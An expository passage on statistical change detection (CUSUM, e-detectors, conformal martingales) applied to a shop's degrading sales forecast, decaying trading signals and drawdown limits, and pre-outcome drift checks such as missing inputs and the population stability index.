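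Like the agent's first way of updating its belief, Wald's test assumes that the forecast's reliability never changes. Removing the lower limit so that the test keeps running doesn't solve this, because the score keeps falling while the forecast is good. Once the forecast degrades, its errors have to reverse that fall before the score can reach the upper limit and raise an alarm.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) with a method known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It uses Wald's scores but never lets the total drop below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

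*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

where *W*ₙ is the score after order *n* and *ℓ*ₙ is that order's contribution, here 1.386 or −0.405. The alarm sounds when *W*ₙ reaches a threshold. A good record earns no credit, so it can't hide a later decline. The score is also the largest total that Wald's test could have reached from any past starting point, which means that the agent doesn't need to guess when the change happened.

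With a healthy forecast, each order changes the score by an average of 0.10 × 1.386 − 0.90 × 0.405 = −0.226, so the score keeps returning to zero. A single error raises it from zero to 1.386, and four correct orders bring it back to zero. With a degraded forecast, the average change is 0.40 × 1.386 − 0.60 × 0.405 = +0.311, so the score rises over time.

A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.908, guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 orders. At 0.311 per order, the statistic takes roughly 6.908 / 0.311 = 22 orders to reach it. Over those orders, the forecast is wrong 40% of the time and the fallback would have been wrong 25% of the time, so the delay adds about 22 × 0.15 = 3.3 errors.

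| Threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Approximate delay | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 = 4.61 | 100 orders | 15 orders | 2.2 |
| ln 1,000 = 6.91 | 1,000 orders | 22 orders | 3.3 |
| ln 10,000 = 9.21 | 10,000 orders | 30 orders | 4.4 |

Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed run length adds only about seven orders to the detection delay. The actual average run length is also longer than the guarantee, at about 9,000 orders in this example with a threshold of ln 1000. The owner's batch review gives a false alarm about once in 2,500 orders and takes three times as long to detect the change, mainly because it uses only the current batch.

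The guarantee doesn't determine which threshold the shop should choose. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) treats that choice as a separate question and derives the best threshold for a sequential test from the prior odds and the cost of each kind of mistake. A similar calculation works for CUSUM. Suppose the forecast degrades about once in 1,000 orders and a false alarm costs 5 units. Raising the threshold by 1 adds about 0.48 units to the cost of each real change and cuts false alarms by 63%. The two effects balance at a threshold of about ln 1,150. If a false alarm costs only 1 unit, the best threshold is about ln 230, and the delay drops to 17 orders.

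CUSUM was used as a practical device before it was proved optimal. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) looked for simple rules that are nearly optimal when false alarms must be rare. Lorden judged rules by their worst-case average delay, considering every possible time of change and every record that could precede it. Let *γ* be the required average run length and *D* the average rise in the score per observation after the change, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For large *γ*, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below ln *γ* / *D*, and CUSUM achieves this bound. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any false-alarm rate. Both results assume independent observations and known error rates before and after the change.

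Shiryaev's version is Bayesian. It uses the belief update for a forecast that can degrade at any time and never recovers, and it raises an alarm when the probability of degradation crosses a threshold. If the assumed chance of a change is correct, this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. CUSUM doesn't require assuming a chance of change, which helps when nobody knows how often a supplier's forecast breaks.

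### Smaller declines and slower outcomes

The 22-order delay depends on how far the forecast's accuracy falls. If it falls to 70% instead of 60%, the same CUSUM rises by only 0.132 per order and takes about 52 orders to reach the threshold. A CUSUM tuned to a 70% forecast would take about 45. The slower alarm leads to only 2.6 extra errors, fewer than when accuracy falls to 60%, because a forecast that is right 70% of the time is only slightly worse than the fallback.

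If accuracy falls to 80%, the score tends to drift down and the alarm seldom sounds. That suits the shop, since the forecast is still more accurate than last year's sales. The average drift turns positive once the error rate passes 22.6%, which happens to be close to the fallback's 25%. But if the fallback were instead right 85% of the time, the agent should stop using a forecast that is right 80% of the time. A CUSUM tuned to tell 80% accuracy from 90% rises by an average of only 0.044 per order after the change and takes about 156 orders to sound the alarm. Over those orders, the agent makes about 7.8 more errors than it would with the fallback. A designer should therefore choose the "degraded" error rate with the fallback's error rate in mind.

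Late outcomes add to the alarm's delay. If the shop learns whether an order was right only 30 orders later, the alarm comes after about 52 orders and 7.8 extra errors. Missing outcomes are worse because they multiply the delay. If the shop checks one order in five, collecting 22 outcomes takes 111 orders, with almost 17 extra errors. An agent whose outcomes arrive much later than that needs an alarm that works on the signal alone.

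### Alarms as bets

The run-length guarantee is easier to understand in terms of gambling. Suppose a bookmaker believes the forecast is healthy and offers fair odds on each order. A winning $1 bet pays $10 on an error and $1.11 on a correct order. A gambler who believes the forecast has degraded starts with $1 and, on each order, bets 40% of her money on an error and 60% on a correct order. An error then multiplies her money by 4 and a correct order multiplies it by 2/3, the same factors as before. If the forecast is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 2/3 = 1, so she can't expect a profit.

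Her fortune is an *e-process*, a running total that starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever she chooses to stop, as long as nothing has changed. Ville's inequality caps the chance that she ever holds *c* dollars at 1/*c*. To see why, suppose she had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20. She could then plan to quit at $20 and would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm that sounds at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how often the agent checks it.

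A single gambler has the same weakness as Wald's score, since a long healthy period leaves her almost nothing to bet with when the forecast degrades. Sending in a new gambler with $1 before every order fixes this. If the forecast is healthy, the gamblers together hold *n* dollars on average after *n* orders, since that is what they brought. So if the alarm sounds when their combined money reaches $1,000, a healthy forecast will last at least 1,000 orders on average before a false alarm.

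This alarm is called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, who can't reach $1,000 before the group's combined money does, so CUSUM's average run length is at least as long. Tracking only the richest gambler also explains most of the gap between the guaranteed 1,000 orders and the actual 9,000.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the argument to cases where the probabilities aren't known. An *e-detector* is a statistic whose expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations so far, if nothing has changed. It can be built from any bets that are fair or unfavourable to the gamblers before the change. In the shop, the guarantee holds even if a healthy forecast's error rate varies from day to day, as long as the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 10%. A designer who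 doesn't know how far accuracy will fall can split each gambler's dollar among several guesses, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector.

Shin and colleagues, for example, looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that the team's average point difference was at most −1 before the change and that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a provable run length for many problems without a known distribution.

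Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, note that an alarm with a long average run length might still often sound falsely early on, because occasional very long runs raise the average. Their method limits the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* observations to *m*/*γ*. The same limit holds for the shop's CUSUM, so with *γ* = 1,000 the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 orders is at most 10%.

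A designer who can't tolerate one false alarm can limit the chance of ever having one, as the single gambler does. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) observes that this often delays detection. This approach suits an alarm that permanently shuts down a system better than one that switches the shop to last year's sales figures for a week.

### Betting on ranks

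The bookmaker had to know that a healthy forecast is wrong at most 10% of the time. Often nobody knows what healthy errors look like, especially if each error has a size, such as the number of items by which a forecast missed. Vladimir Vovk's *conformal test martingales* avoid this problem by betting on the ranks of the errors, which requires only that healthy errors be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same errors is equally likely. This holds for independent errors from an unchanging source, but not for errors that come in streaks or grow every winter.

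If the errors are exchangeable, the latest one is equally likely to take any rank among those seen so far. For example, the twentieth error has a one in twenty chance of being the largest. Let *p* be the share of errors so far, including the latest, that are at least as large as the latest one, with ties broken at random. A gambler who expects errors to grow can take a bet that multiplies her money by 1/(2√*p*). This multiplier is 5 when *p* is 0.01 and 0.5 when *p* is 1, and it averages 1 when every value of *p* is equally likely. Ville's inequality then applies, whatever distribution the errors have while the signal is healthy.

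Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the usual versions can be very slow to raise an alarm. When they limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy period. When they guarantee a run length instead, the delay can grow with the square root of that run length. Starting new bets at every observation and learning which bets work best makes the delay grow only with the logarithm of those quantities. In one simulation with a late change, a version with restarts was about 350 times faster.

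Records of past faults allow a more targeted bet. In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) train a classifier on old examples of normal and abnormal data and bet on the labels it gives to new data. This suits text or images, for which a ranking by size makes little sense. But the new fault must look enough like an old one for the classifier to recognize it.

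### Han and Qu's experiment

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, checked whether the guarantee holds on real forecasts. They used three published forecasting models, unchanged, and five public data sets: two from electricity transformers and one each on weather, electricity use and road traffic. A small program called a Kalman filter corrected the models' forecasts as results came in. A conformal test martingale ranked each of the filter's errors against the previous 250 and sounded the alarm when the gambler's money reached $20. After an alarm, the gambler went back to $1 and the filter entered a 50-step recovery period, in which it reset its uncertainty estimate and adapted faster, on the assumption that the data had changed. Han and Qu fixed the design and the criteria for success before the runs.

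In a first test, the monitor received independent random scores. Under each condition tested, at most 1 of 60 runs had an alarm, while Ville's inequality allows an average of up to 3. On the real data, all 135 runs had alarms, while the inequality would allow an average of at most about 7 if the errors were exchangeable. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

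The 135 runs provide less evidence than 135 independent runs would, because they reuse the same five data sets with different models, random seeds and versions of the system. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, since weather and traffic do change and Han and Qu don't claim that their data were stable. But the system can also produce alarms without any change, as it did in all 60 runs when Han and Qu tested the whole system on artificial data with a fixed pattern and random noise.

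The automatic response then made the forecasts worse. On the weather data, the filter had a short period of large errors even without a monitor. With the monitor, alarms came every 5 to 10 steps during this period and kept restarting the recovery. For one forecasting model, the monitor made the error at the worst step 12 times as large and raised the average error over the run from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. For the other two models, the filter's errors grew so large that Han and Qu had to stop all six runs early.

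Further tests traced the collapse to the reset, since faster adaptation alone never caused it. The collapse also depended on the filter receiving the true values for all 96 forecast steps immediately, which is unrealistic. When Han and Qu delayed the values by 96 steps, the collapse disappeared, but the average error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as without the monitor. Even on artificial data with real changes, which the response was meant to handle, the system adapted more slowly than the plain filter in all three trials.

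One part of the system did help by limiting the effect of any single extreme error on the filter. This limit requires no statistical guarantee. When Han and Qu added isolated spikes to 5% of the true values in one transformer data set, the plain filter's error rose by 332%, compared with 15% with the limit. The limit helped little against lasting faults. A shift over a block of 5% of the steps raised the error of every version by at least 780% on both transformer data sets.

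### Why the alarms kept sounding

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, identifies one cause. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one surprising value affects 96 scores in a row and the martingale counts the same evidence repeatedly. In a simulation with no other problem, a standard conformal martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no targets, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped. A shop that makes a four-week forecast every week would face the same problem.

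Besides overlap, the filter's estimate of the noise also caused alarms. It was still settling, and it caused most of the alarms in the artificial data without drift. Starting the estimate at its true value cut the number of runs with alarms from 60 to 2. On the real data, keeping the estimate fixed made no difference. The errors of the unchanged forecasting models, with no filter, also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, because real forecast errors come in streaks even without a filter correcting them.

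The follow-up also shows why an agent should monitor the original signal and not its own corrected version. When Han and colleagues introduced a large, lasting change, the filter absorbed it within 96 steps, and its errors looked normal again. The original models' errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. Within 960 steps, an e-detector applied to the original errors sounded in 28 of 45 runs, compared with none when applied to the filter's errors and none when there was no change. With realistic delays, the filter's forecasts were also worse than the uncorrected ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

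The harm a false alarm does depends on the response as well as the threshold. When the true values arrived immediately, removing the reset but keeping the rest of the recovery reduced the number of collapsed runs from 60 of 450 to 1 of 450. When the values were delayed, collapses were rare with or without the reset. An agent that can't trust its false-alarm rate should have a response that does little damage when the alarm is wrong.

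### Thresholds for errors that come in streaks

The shop's CUSUM has the same weakness. Five errors in a row take the score to 6.93, just past the threshold. If errors are independent, a healthy forecast gets any given five orders all wrong once in 100,000 times. But if a public holiday spoils a week of five orders every year, the alarm will sound every year.

Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect, because a streak multiplies the gambler's money at every step. Han and Qu replayed their real data through e-detectors with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and every detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs. At 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms, whereas exchangeable errors would have produced between one and five on average. The detectors worked correctly on independent data, so switching to a newer detector doesn't solve the problem.

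One remedy is to space out the evidence. Han and colleagues prove that using only every 96th score restores the guarantee in their simplest simulation, where this spacing keeps the targets from overlapping. On real data, it reduced the runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11 of 45, which is still above 5%. Spacing also slows detection. If the shop counts only one order a week, a bad holiday week contributes one error instead of five, but collecting the usual 22 outcomes takes 22 weeks.

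Another remedy is to model the streaks. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM for dependent data that calculates each score from the probability of the outcome given all earlier ones. Suppose holidays last several days, so that after one error a healthy forecast has a 30% chance of another, while a degraded forecast has a 40% chance. The second error then multiplies the odds by 1.33 instead of 4 and adds 0.29 to the score. This method uses every order, but the guarantee now depends on whether the model of the streaks is right.

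The threshold can also come from past data. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, run the monitor on records in which nothing changed and note the highest value it reaches in each. With 19 such records and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the highest of the 19 values. With 99 records, it is the fifth highest. If a new record in which nothing changed is exchangeable with the old ones, the chance that the monitor exceeds the threshold on it is at most 5%.

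Ding and colleagues mainly want to speed up detection, since Ville's threshold of $20 is often higher than necessary. But their proof compares whole records, so it allows for streaks within a record. For data like Han and Qu's, the method could give a threshold far above $20, or show that no useful threshold exists because healthy records already reach the values a fault would produce.

The method needs a lot of healthy data, and its guarantee covers only as many orders as each record contains. The records also have to be comparable, so those from a quiet summer are of little use in December. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over 1,000 orders, the shop would need at least 19 healthy records of that length, or 19,000 orders. For the same limit over 100 orders it would need only 1,900, but a 5% chance in every 100 orders means about one false alarm every 2,000 orders.

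## Retiring a trading signal that has stopped working

The shop's alarm can detect a failed forecast in about 22 orders because each order provides a fair amount of evidence. Financial trading results depend mostly on luck, so a signal can be useless for years before its record looks unusual.

A *predictive trading signal* is a number that helps forecast which investments will do better than others. A well-known example is a stock's recent return, because the stocks that have risen most tend to keep outperforming, a pattern called momentum. An investor ranks stocks by the signal, buys those at the top and sells short those at the bottom, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The profit on this *long-short portfolio* depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' returns. A decayed trading signal is usually of the accurate but unrelated kind.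 In the case of momentum, the past returns are still correct but no longer predict future ones.

### Returns after publication

Some signals never worked. Researchers who test hundreds of candidates will find a few that fit past prices by coincidence. Others work until enough investors trade on them, which is called *crowding*, and the buying removes the bargains. Signals can also stop working because markets change. After US exchanges switched from fractional to decimal prices in 2001, cheaper, automated trading made it easier to correct mispriced stocks.

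McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the timing of falls in returns to separate coincidence from crowding. They measured the long-short returns of 97 predictors from 80 studies in three periods. The average was 0.582% a month in the original study's sample, 0.402% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Comparing each predictor with its own returns in the original sample, they estimated a fall of 26% before publication and 58% after it. A coincidence should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, so it explains at most the 26% fall before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the fall after publication to investors who learned from the research.

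Other evidence supports that reading. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short selling increased in the stocks the predictors ranked lowest, relative to those ranked highest. Returns after publication were lower for portfolios of stocks that are cheap to trade. The fall in returns was still 53% after McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all the predictors in each month. But the fall had no clear starting date. Returns stayed near their pre-publication level for two years after publication and dropped further in the third and fourth.

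More recent returns are lower still. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published signals and found a median return of 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among roughly the 3,000 largest stocks, the median after 2005 was 0.07% a month before trading costs. These results are for signals traded individually as published, and combinations of signals or private data may do better.

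Chen and Welch also checked whether the surviving signals were better than the rest or only luckier. They used each signal's t-statistic, which is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. If 200 signals were all worthless, chance alone would give their t-statistics a variance of about 1, and the variance for the actual signals was 1.09. Adjusting for luck cut the best signal's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. An agent that keeps the signals that did best recently and drops those that did worst would therefore be sorting them mostly by luck.

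### Fund losses in 2025 and 2026

Hedge funds that trade by algorithm keep their signals private, but their results show that a short record can mislead. According to Goldman Sachs figures in *How hedge funds performed in turbulent July* (Mackenzie and Mandl, 2025), systematic stock funds were heading for their worst month ever in July 2025. They recovered half the loss after 25 July and finished the month down 2%, though still up 10% for the year. A manager who shut down a typical fund's strategy on 25 July would have missed that recovery.

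Systematic funds' returns were just as erratic the following year. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reported that the funds' gains for 2026 fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later. Yet Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September* described July to September as the best quarter in 24 years for an index of such funds. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reported that they lost 3.6% in October. Decay in the underlying signals is unlikely to explain swings this fast.

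Crowded trades are a more likely cause. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) describes funds that sold at the same time to limit their losses, which moved prices further against them. A stopping rule that many funds share can therefore add to the losses that trigger it. This also makes losses come in streaks, as the shop's errors do during holidays.

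Comparing a fund with its peers helps to show whether a loss is specific to that fund. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that stock pickers, systematic funds and funds that run many strategies all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026, which had not happened between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. If every fund falls together, one fund's loss is weak evidence about its own signal. But the comparison can't rule out that the whole group's signals are decaying.

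### The Sharpe ratio and detection time

The *Sharpe ratio* is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset such as cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, or *volatility*. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10% beats cash by 10% a year on average, but does worse than cash in about one year in six. If its signal stops working and the ratio falls to zero, it does worse than cash in half of all years. A single year of doing worse than cash therefore only triples the odds that the signal has stopped working.

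A CUSUM, the running score that never drops below zero, can add up this evidence continuously. Assume that returns follow a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, around a steady average gain. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the standard formulas. If *μ* is the drop in the annual Sharpe ratio and *h* is the alarm threshold, then in years:

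- average time to a false alarm = (2/*μ*²)(*e*ʰ − *h* − 1)
- average detection delay = (2/*μ*²)(*e*⁻ʰ + *h* − 1)

Suppose the ratio falls from 1 to 0 and the manager accepts one false alarm in 20 years. Then *μ* = 1, and *e*ʰ − *h* − 1 must equal 10, which gives a threshold of about 2.61. The average delay is 2 × (0.07 + 2.61 − 1), or about 3.4 years.

A cleverer rule would not help, because CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in this setting, a result that *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) credits to Shiryaev and Beibel. Nor would more frequent data, since the formulas already assume continuous observation. The delay depends only on the size of the drop and the tolerance for false alarms. With one false alarm every 20 years, it is:

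| Sharpe ratio before it falls to zero | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 0.8 years |

Accepting a false alarm every five years would cut the delay for a ratio of 1 to 1.7 years.

Published signals are harder to monitor because they start weaker and usually decay only partly. McLean and Pontiff's predictors had an average t-statistic of 3.55 over samples of about 27 years, which corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.7. If that ratio fell by 58%, a CUSUM tuned to a drop of that size would take about 7.8 years to detect it.

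The manager may also be wrong about the signal's initial ratio. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) notes that providers tend to launch strategies after unusually favourable periods, so the historical test overstates their performance. If the manager believed the ratio was 1 but it had been 0.5 all along, the alarm would sound after about 6.8 years on average instead of 20, even though the ratio had not changed.

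A dead signal earns nothing on average before trading costs, so a delay of 3.4 years in retiring it loses only those costs. Chen and Welch cite estimates that imply costs of around 0.2% a month, or about 8% over the delay. The healthy strategy would earn 7.6% a year after the same costs, so shutting it down by mistake for 13 months would lose as much as the whole delay.

### Drawdown limits

Many firms use a simpler rule. A *drawdown* is the loss since a portfolio's highest value, and the firm closes a strategy when its drawdown passes a set limit. The same model shows how well this works. Let *d* be the limit divided by annual volatility, with returns measured relative to cash. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches the limit after (*e*²ᵈ − 2*d* − 1)/2 years on average, and a strategy with a ratio of zero reaches it after *d*² years. At 10% volatility, this gives:

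| Drawdown limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the signal dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 15% | 8.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 19% | 20 years | 3.6 years |
| 25% | 71 years | 6.3 years |

The 19% limit is only about three months slower than CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate. The rules are closely related because the CUSUM score is itself a drawdown, measured after deducting half the healthy return (here 5% a year). The level of the limit matters far more than the choice between these rules. For example, a healthy strategy would breach a 10% limit about every two years.

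Bailey and López de Prado ask how long a manager should be allowed to recover from a loss in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*. Under standard assumptions, the expected gain grows in proportion to time, while the likely range of luck grows with the square root of time. The loss at a given level of bad luck therefore deepens at first and then shrinks. Recovery takes three times as long as the loss took to build up, which they call the "triple penance rule".

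For the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the 5th percentile of cumulative returns reaches its lowest point, a 6.8% loss, after about eight months and takes another two years to return to zero. A two-year recovery is therefore compatible with a healthy signal. But 6.8% would be a terrible drawdown limit, because the 5% chance applies only to a single date. As before, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, and a firm that checked the drawdown continuously would close the healthy strategy after nine months on average.

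Streaks in returns make firms more likely to retire a signal that still works. Bailey and López de Prado estimate that firms that wrongly assume returns are independent and normally distributed fire up to three times as many skilled managers as they intended.

### When stop-loss rules pay

A drawdown limit can serve as a test of whether a signal still works, but a firm may also use a loss limit just to improve its returns. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, studied a rule that sells everything when the return over a recent window falls below a limit, holds a safe asset, and buys back after one sufficiently good period. They define the *stopping premium* as the change in average return that the rule produces:

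stopping premium = *p* × (safe return − strategy's average return while stopped)

Here *p* is the share of time that the rule keeps the investor out of the strategy. If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't predict future returns, so the investor gives up the strategy's usual advantage over cash whenever the rule is active. If the strategy earns 10% a year more than cash and the rule keeps the investor out a fifth of the time, the rule costs 2% a year.

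The result can reverse if returns have momentum, so that one bad month tends to follow another. Kaminski and Lo show that, with reasonable limits, the rule pays if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least the Sharpe ratio for a period of that length. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.29 a month, so guaranteeing a gain would take a monthly correlation of at least 0.29, which is demanding. If returns tend to reverse instead, the rule costs even more than under a random walk, because it sells before the rebound.

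Their third case is closer to signal decay. The strategy switches between a good state with average return *μ*₁ and a bad one with average return *μ*₂, and the safe return *r* lies between them. The rule pays if the share of stopped time that falls in the bad state is at least

(*μ*₁ − *r*) / (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)

This is the shop's break-even belief with cash as the fallback. For a strategy that earns 7.6% above cash when healthy and loses 2.4% to trading costs when dead, the break-even is 76%. Without trading costs it would be 100%, since a dead signal would match cash on average. Stopping could not raise the average return, but it would still remove a risk that brings no reward.

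Kaminski and Lo also tested the rule on US stock-index futures from 1993 to 2011, with Treasury note futures as the safer asset. Rules that reacted over short periods often lowered returns, while some that worked over months raised them and cut volatility. In one version, the Sharpe ratio rose by as much as 20%. The test covers one market, in a period when bonds often did well after stocks fell, and it uses a stock index rather than a decaying signal. In a thesis on US stocks, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules gave lower average returns than an optimized benchmark but reduced the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets.

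Momentum in a strategy's returns makes it more profitable to leave after a loss, because the next period will probably be bad too. But it also makes deep drawdowns more common in healthy strategies, so a loss is weaker evidence that the signal has stopped working. A loss limit is therefore better suited to pausing a strategy than to retiring it.

A firm can also shrink a position in steps. Kaminski and Lo mention reducing the invested share as losses mount, but they analyse only the all-or-nothing rule. The argument for steps is that an investor who weighs average return against variance should hold a position roughly in proportion to the expected return. If there is a 40% chance that the signal is dead and earns nothing, the expected return is 60% of its healthy level, so the position should be about 60% of its usual size. A firm that sells in steps also misses less of any recovery, but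 it trades more often and keeps some money in a dead signal for longer.

### Stopping because of a known cause

Because losses reveal a dead signal so slowly, there is a strong case for acting on a known change in whatever made the signal work. In the Sharpe-ratio example, each year of returns from a dead signal typically multiplies the odds that it is dead by about 1.6. At that rate, it takes about six years for the probability that the signal is dead to rise from 5% to 50%. A manager who learns that an exchange has changed its trading rules, or that a data supplier has changed its method, might reach 50% in a day.

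Publication is one such event, but it is a better reason to reduce a position than to exit it completely. The predictors McLean and Pontiff studied kept 42% of their original returns on average after publication, and their tests rejected the hypothesis that the returns had disappeared entirely. The remaining return is worth pursuing only if it exceeds trading costs, and Chen and Welch's results suggest that it often won't for large stocks.

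People can easily invent a cause for a signal's decline after the fact. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) corrects an example of this in its earlier version, which fitted a curve to falling returns and interpreted deviations from it as crowding. The revised paper points out that changes in risk, trading costs or the sample, or chance, could produce similar patterns. *AlphaAgent* (2025) also attributes the decline of widely used signals in Chinese stocks largely to crowding. The signals' correlation with later returns fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to almost zero over five years, but that fall alone doesn't establish the cause.

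An invented cause can just as easily justify keeping a signal that has stopped working. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the losses of October 2026 partly to the unwinding of crowded AI positions. That may well be correct, but any manager who lost money that month could give the same explanation, including one whose signal had stopped working.

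The best protection is to list the causes in advance, each with a measurement that doesn't depend on the strategy's returns. A firm might decide to halve a position when a journal publishes the signal, and to halve it again if short selling in the relevant stocks doubles. It would keep a drawdown limit for causes that nobody listed. If someone proposes a new cause only after a loss and has no separate evidence for it, the firm should not use that explanation to retire the signal or relax the limit.

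## Alarms before outcomes are known

A CUSUM on errors needs outcomes, which many agents get late or never. A hospital must wait 30 days to score a model's 30-day prediction, and most of a research assistant's answers may never be checked. An operator can still watch for signs of trouble, such as missing inputs, unusual values, a drop in the model's stated confidence, disagreement with another source, or a changed reply to a fixed test query. These signs can produce false alarms or miss a drop in accuracy altogether, so their value depends on how often they coincide with a real loss.

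### Late, missing and impossible values

The simplest checks test whether a value is recent, present and possible. A timestamp check would have rejected the frozen LUNA price. In the shop, the agent could reject a forecast that repeats yesterday's figures for every product, leaves products out or predicts negative sales. Range limits should exclude only impossible values, since a limit set at last year's highest sales would reject a correct forecast of a record December. The agent should also count missing values before any software fills them in, because filling a gap with the last known value replaces a missing signal with a stale one.

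Missing values were a useful warning in hospitals. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models. The main measure was *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

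In the system that predicted sudden deterioration, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. AUROC, a more common measure, barely changed at first, going from 0.82 to 0.81, and then fell to 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A model can keep ranking patients correctly while the risks it assigns become badly wrong, which matters if staff act whenever the risk passes a fixed threshold.

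Kopanitsa then compared possible warning signs that can be measured before outcomes are known. The share of missing inputs had standardized coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 in the four systems, meaning that calibration was worse when more inputs were missing. For changes in patient demographics, the coefficients were only −0.03 to −0.06. Missing inputs could plausibly worsen calibration, since in two of the systems they were often recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, and a model has less information without them. But all four systems lost calibration over time, so other things that worsened over the same months could explain part of the link. The study also set no alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

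### The population stability index

Inputs can be complete and possible but still unusual. A drift statistic measures how far recent values differ from a reference period. The *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders often use to monitor credit scores, sorts values into bands and compares the share in each band. If *e*ᵢ is the reference share in band *i* and *a*ᵢ is the recent share,

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

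No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The shop could apply the index to the forecasts themselves:

| Forecast, items per day | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 21–40 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 41–60 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Over 60 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.127, which is moderate drift by the usual convention, where values from 0.1 to 0.25 are moderate and higher values are substantial. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention.

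This convention ignores sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of recent values). For 100 forecasts in four bands, that average is 0.03, so a PSI of 0.127 probably reflects a real change. For 20 forecasts, it is 0.15, so a PSI of 0.127 would not be evidence of a change.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the effect by drawing daily batches from an unchanging data set, with ten bands and an alarm threshold of 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm sounded on all 30 days. With 200 it sounded on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it never sounded. The formula gives an average of 0.18 for 50 records, close enough to the threshold that an alarm is nearly certain when several inputs are monitored.

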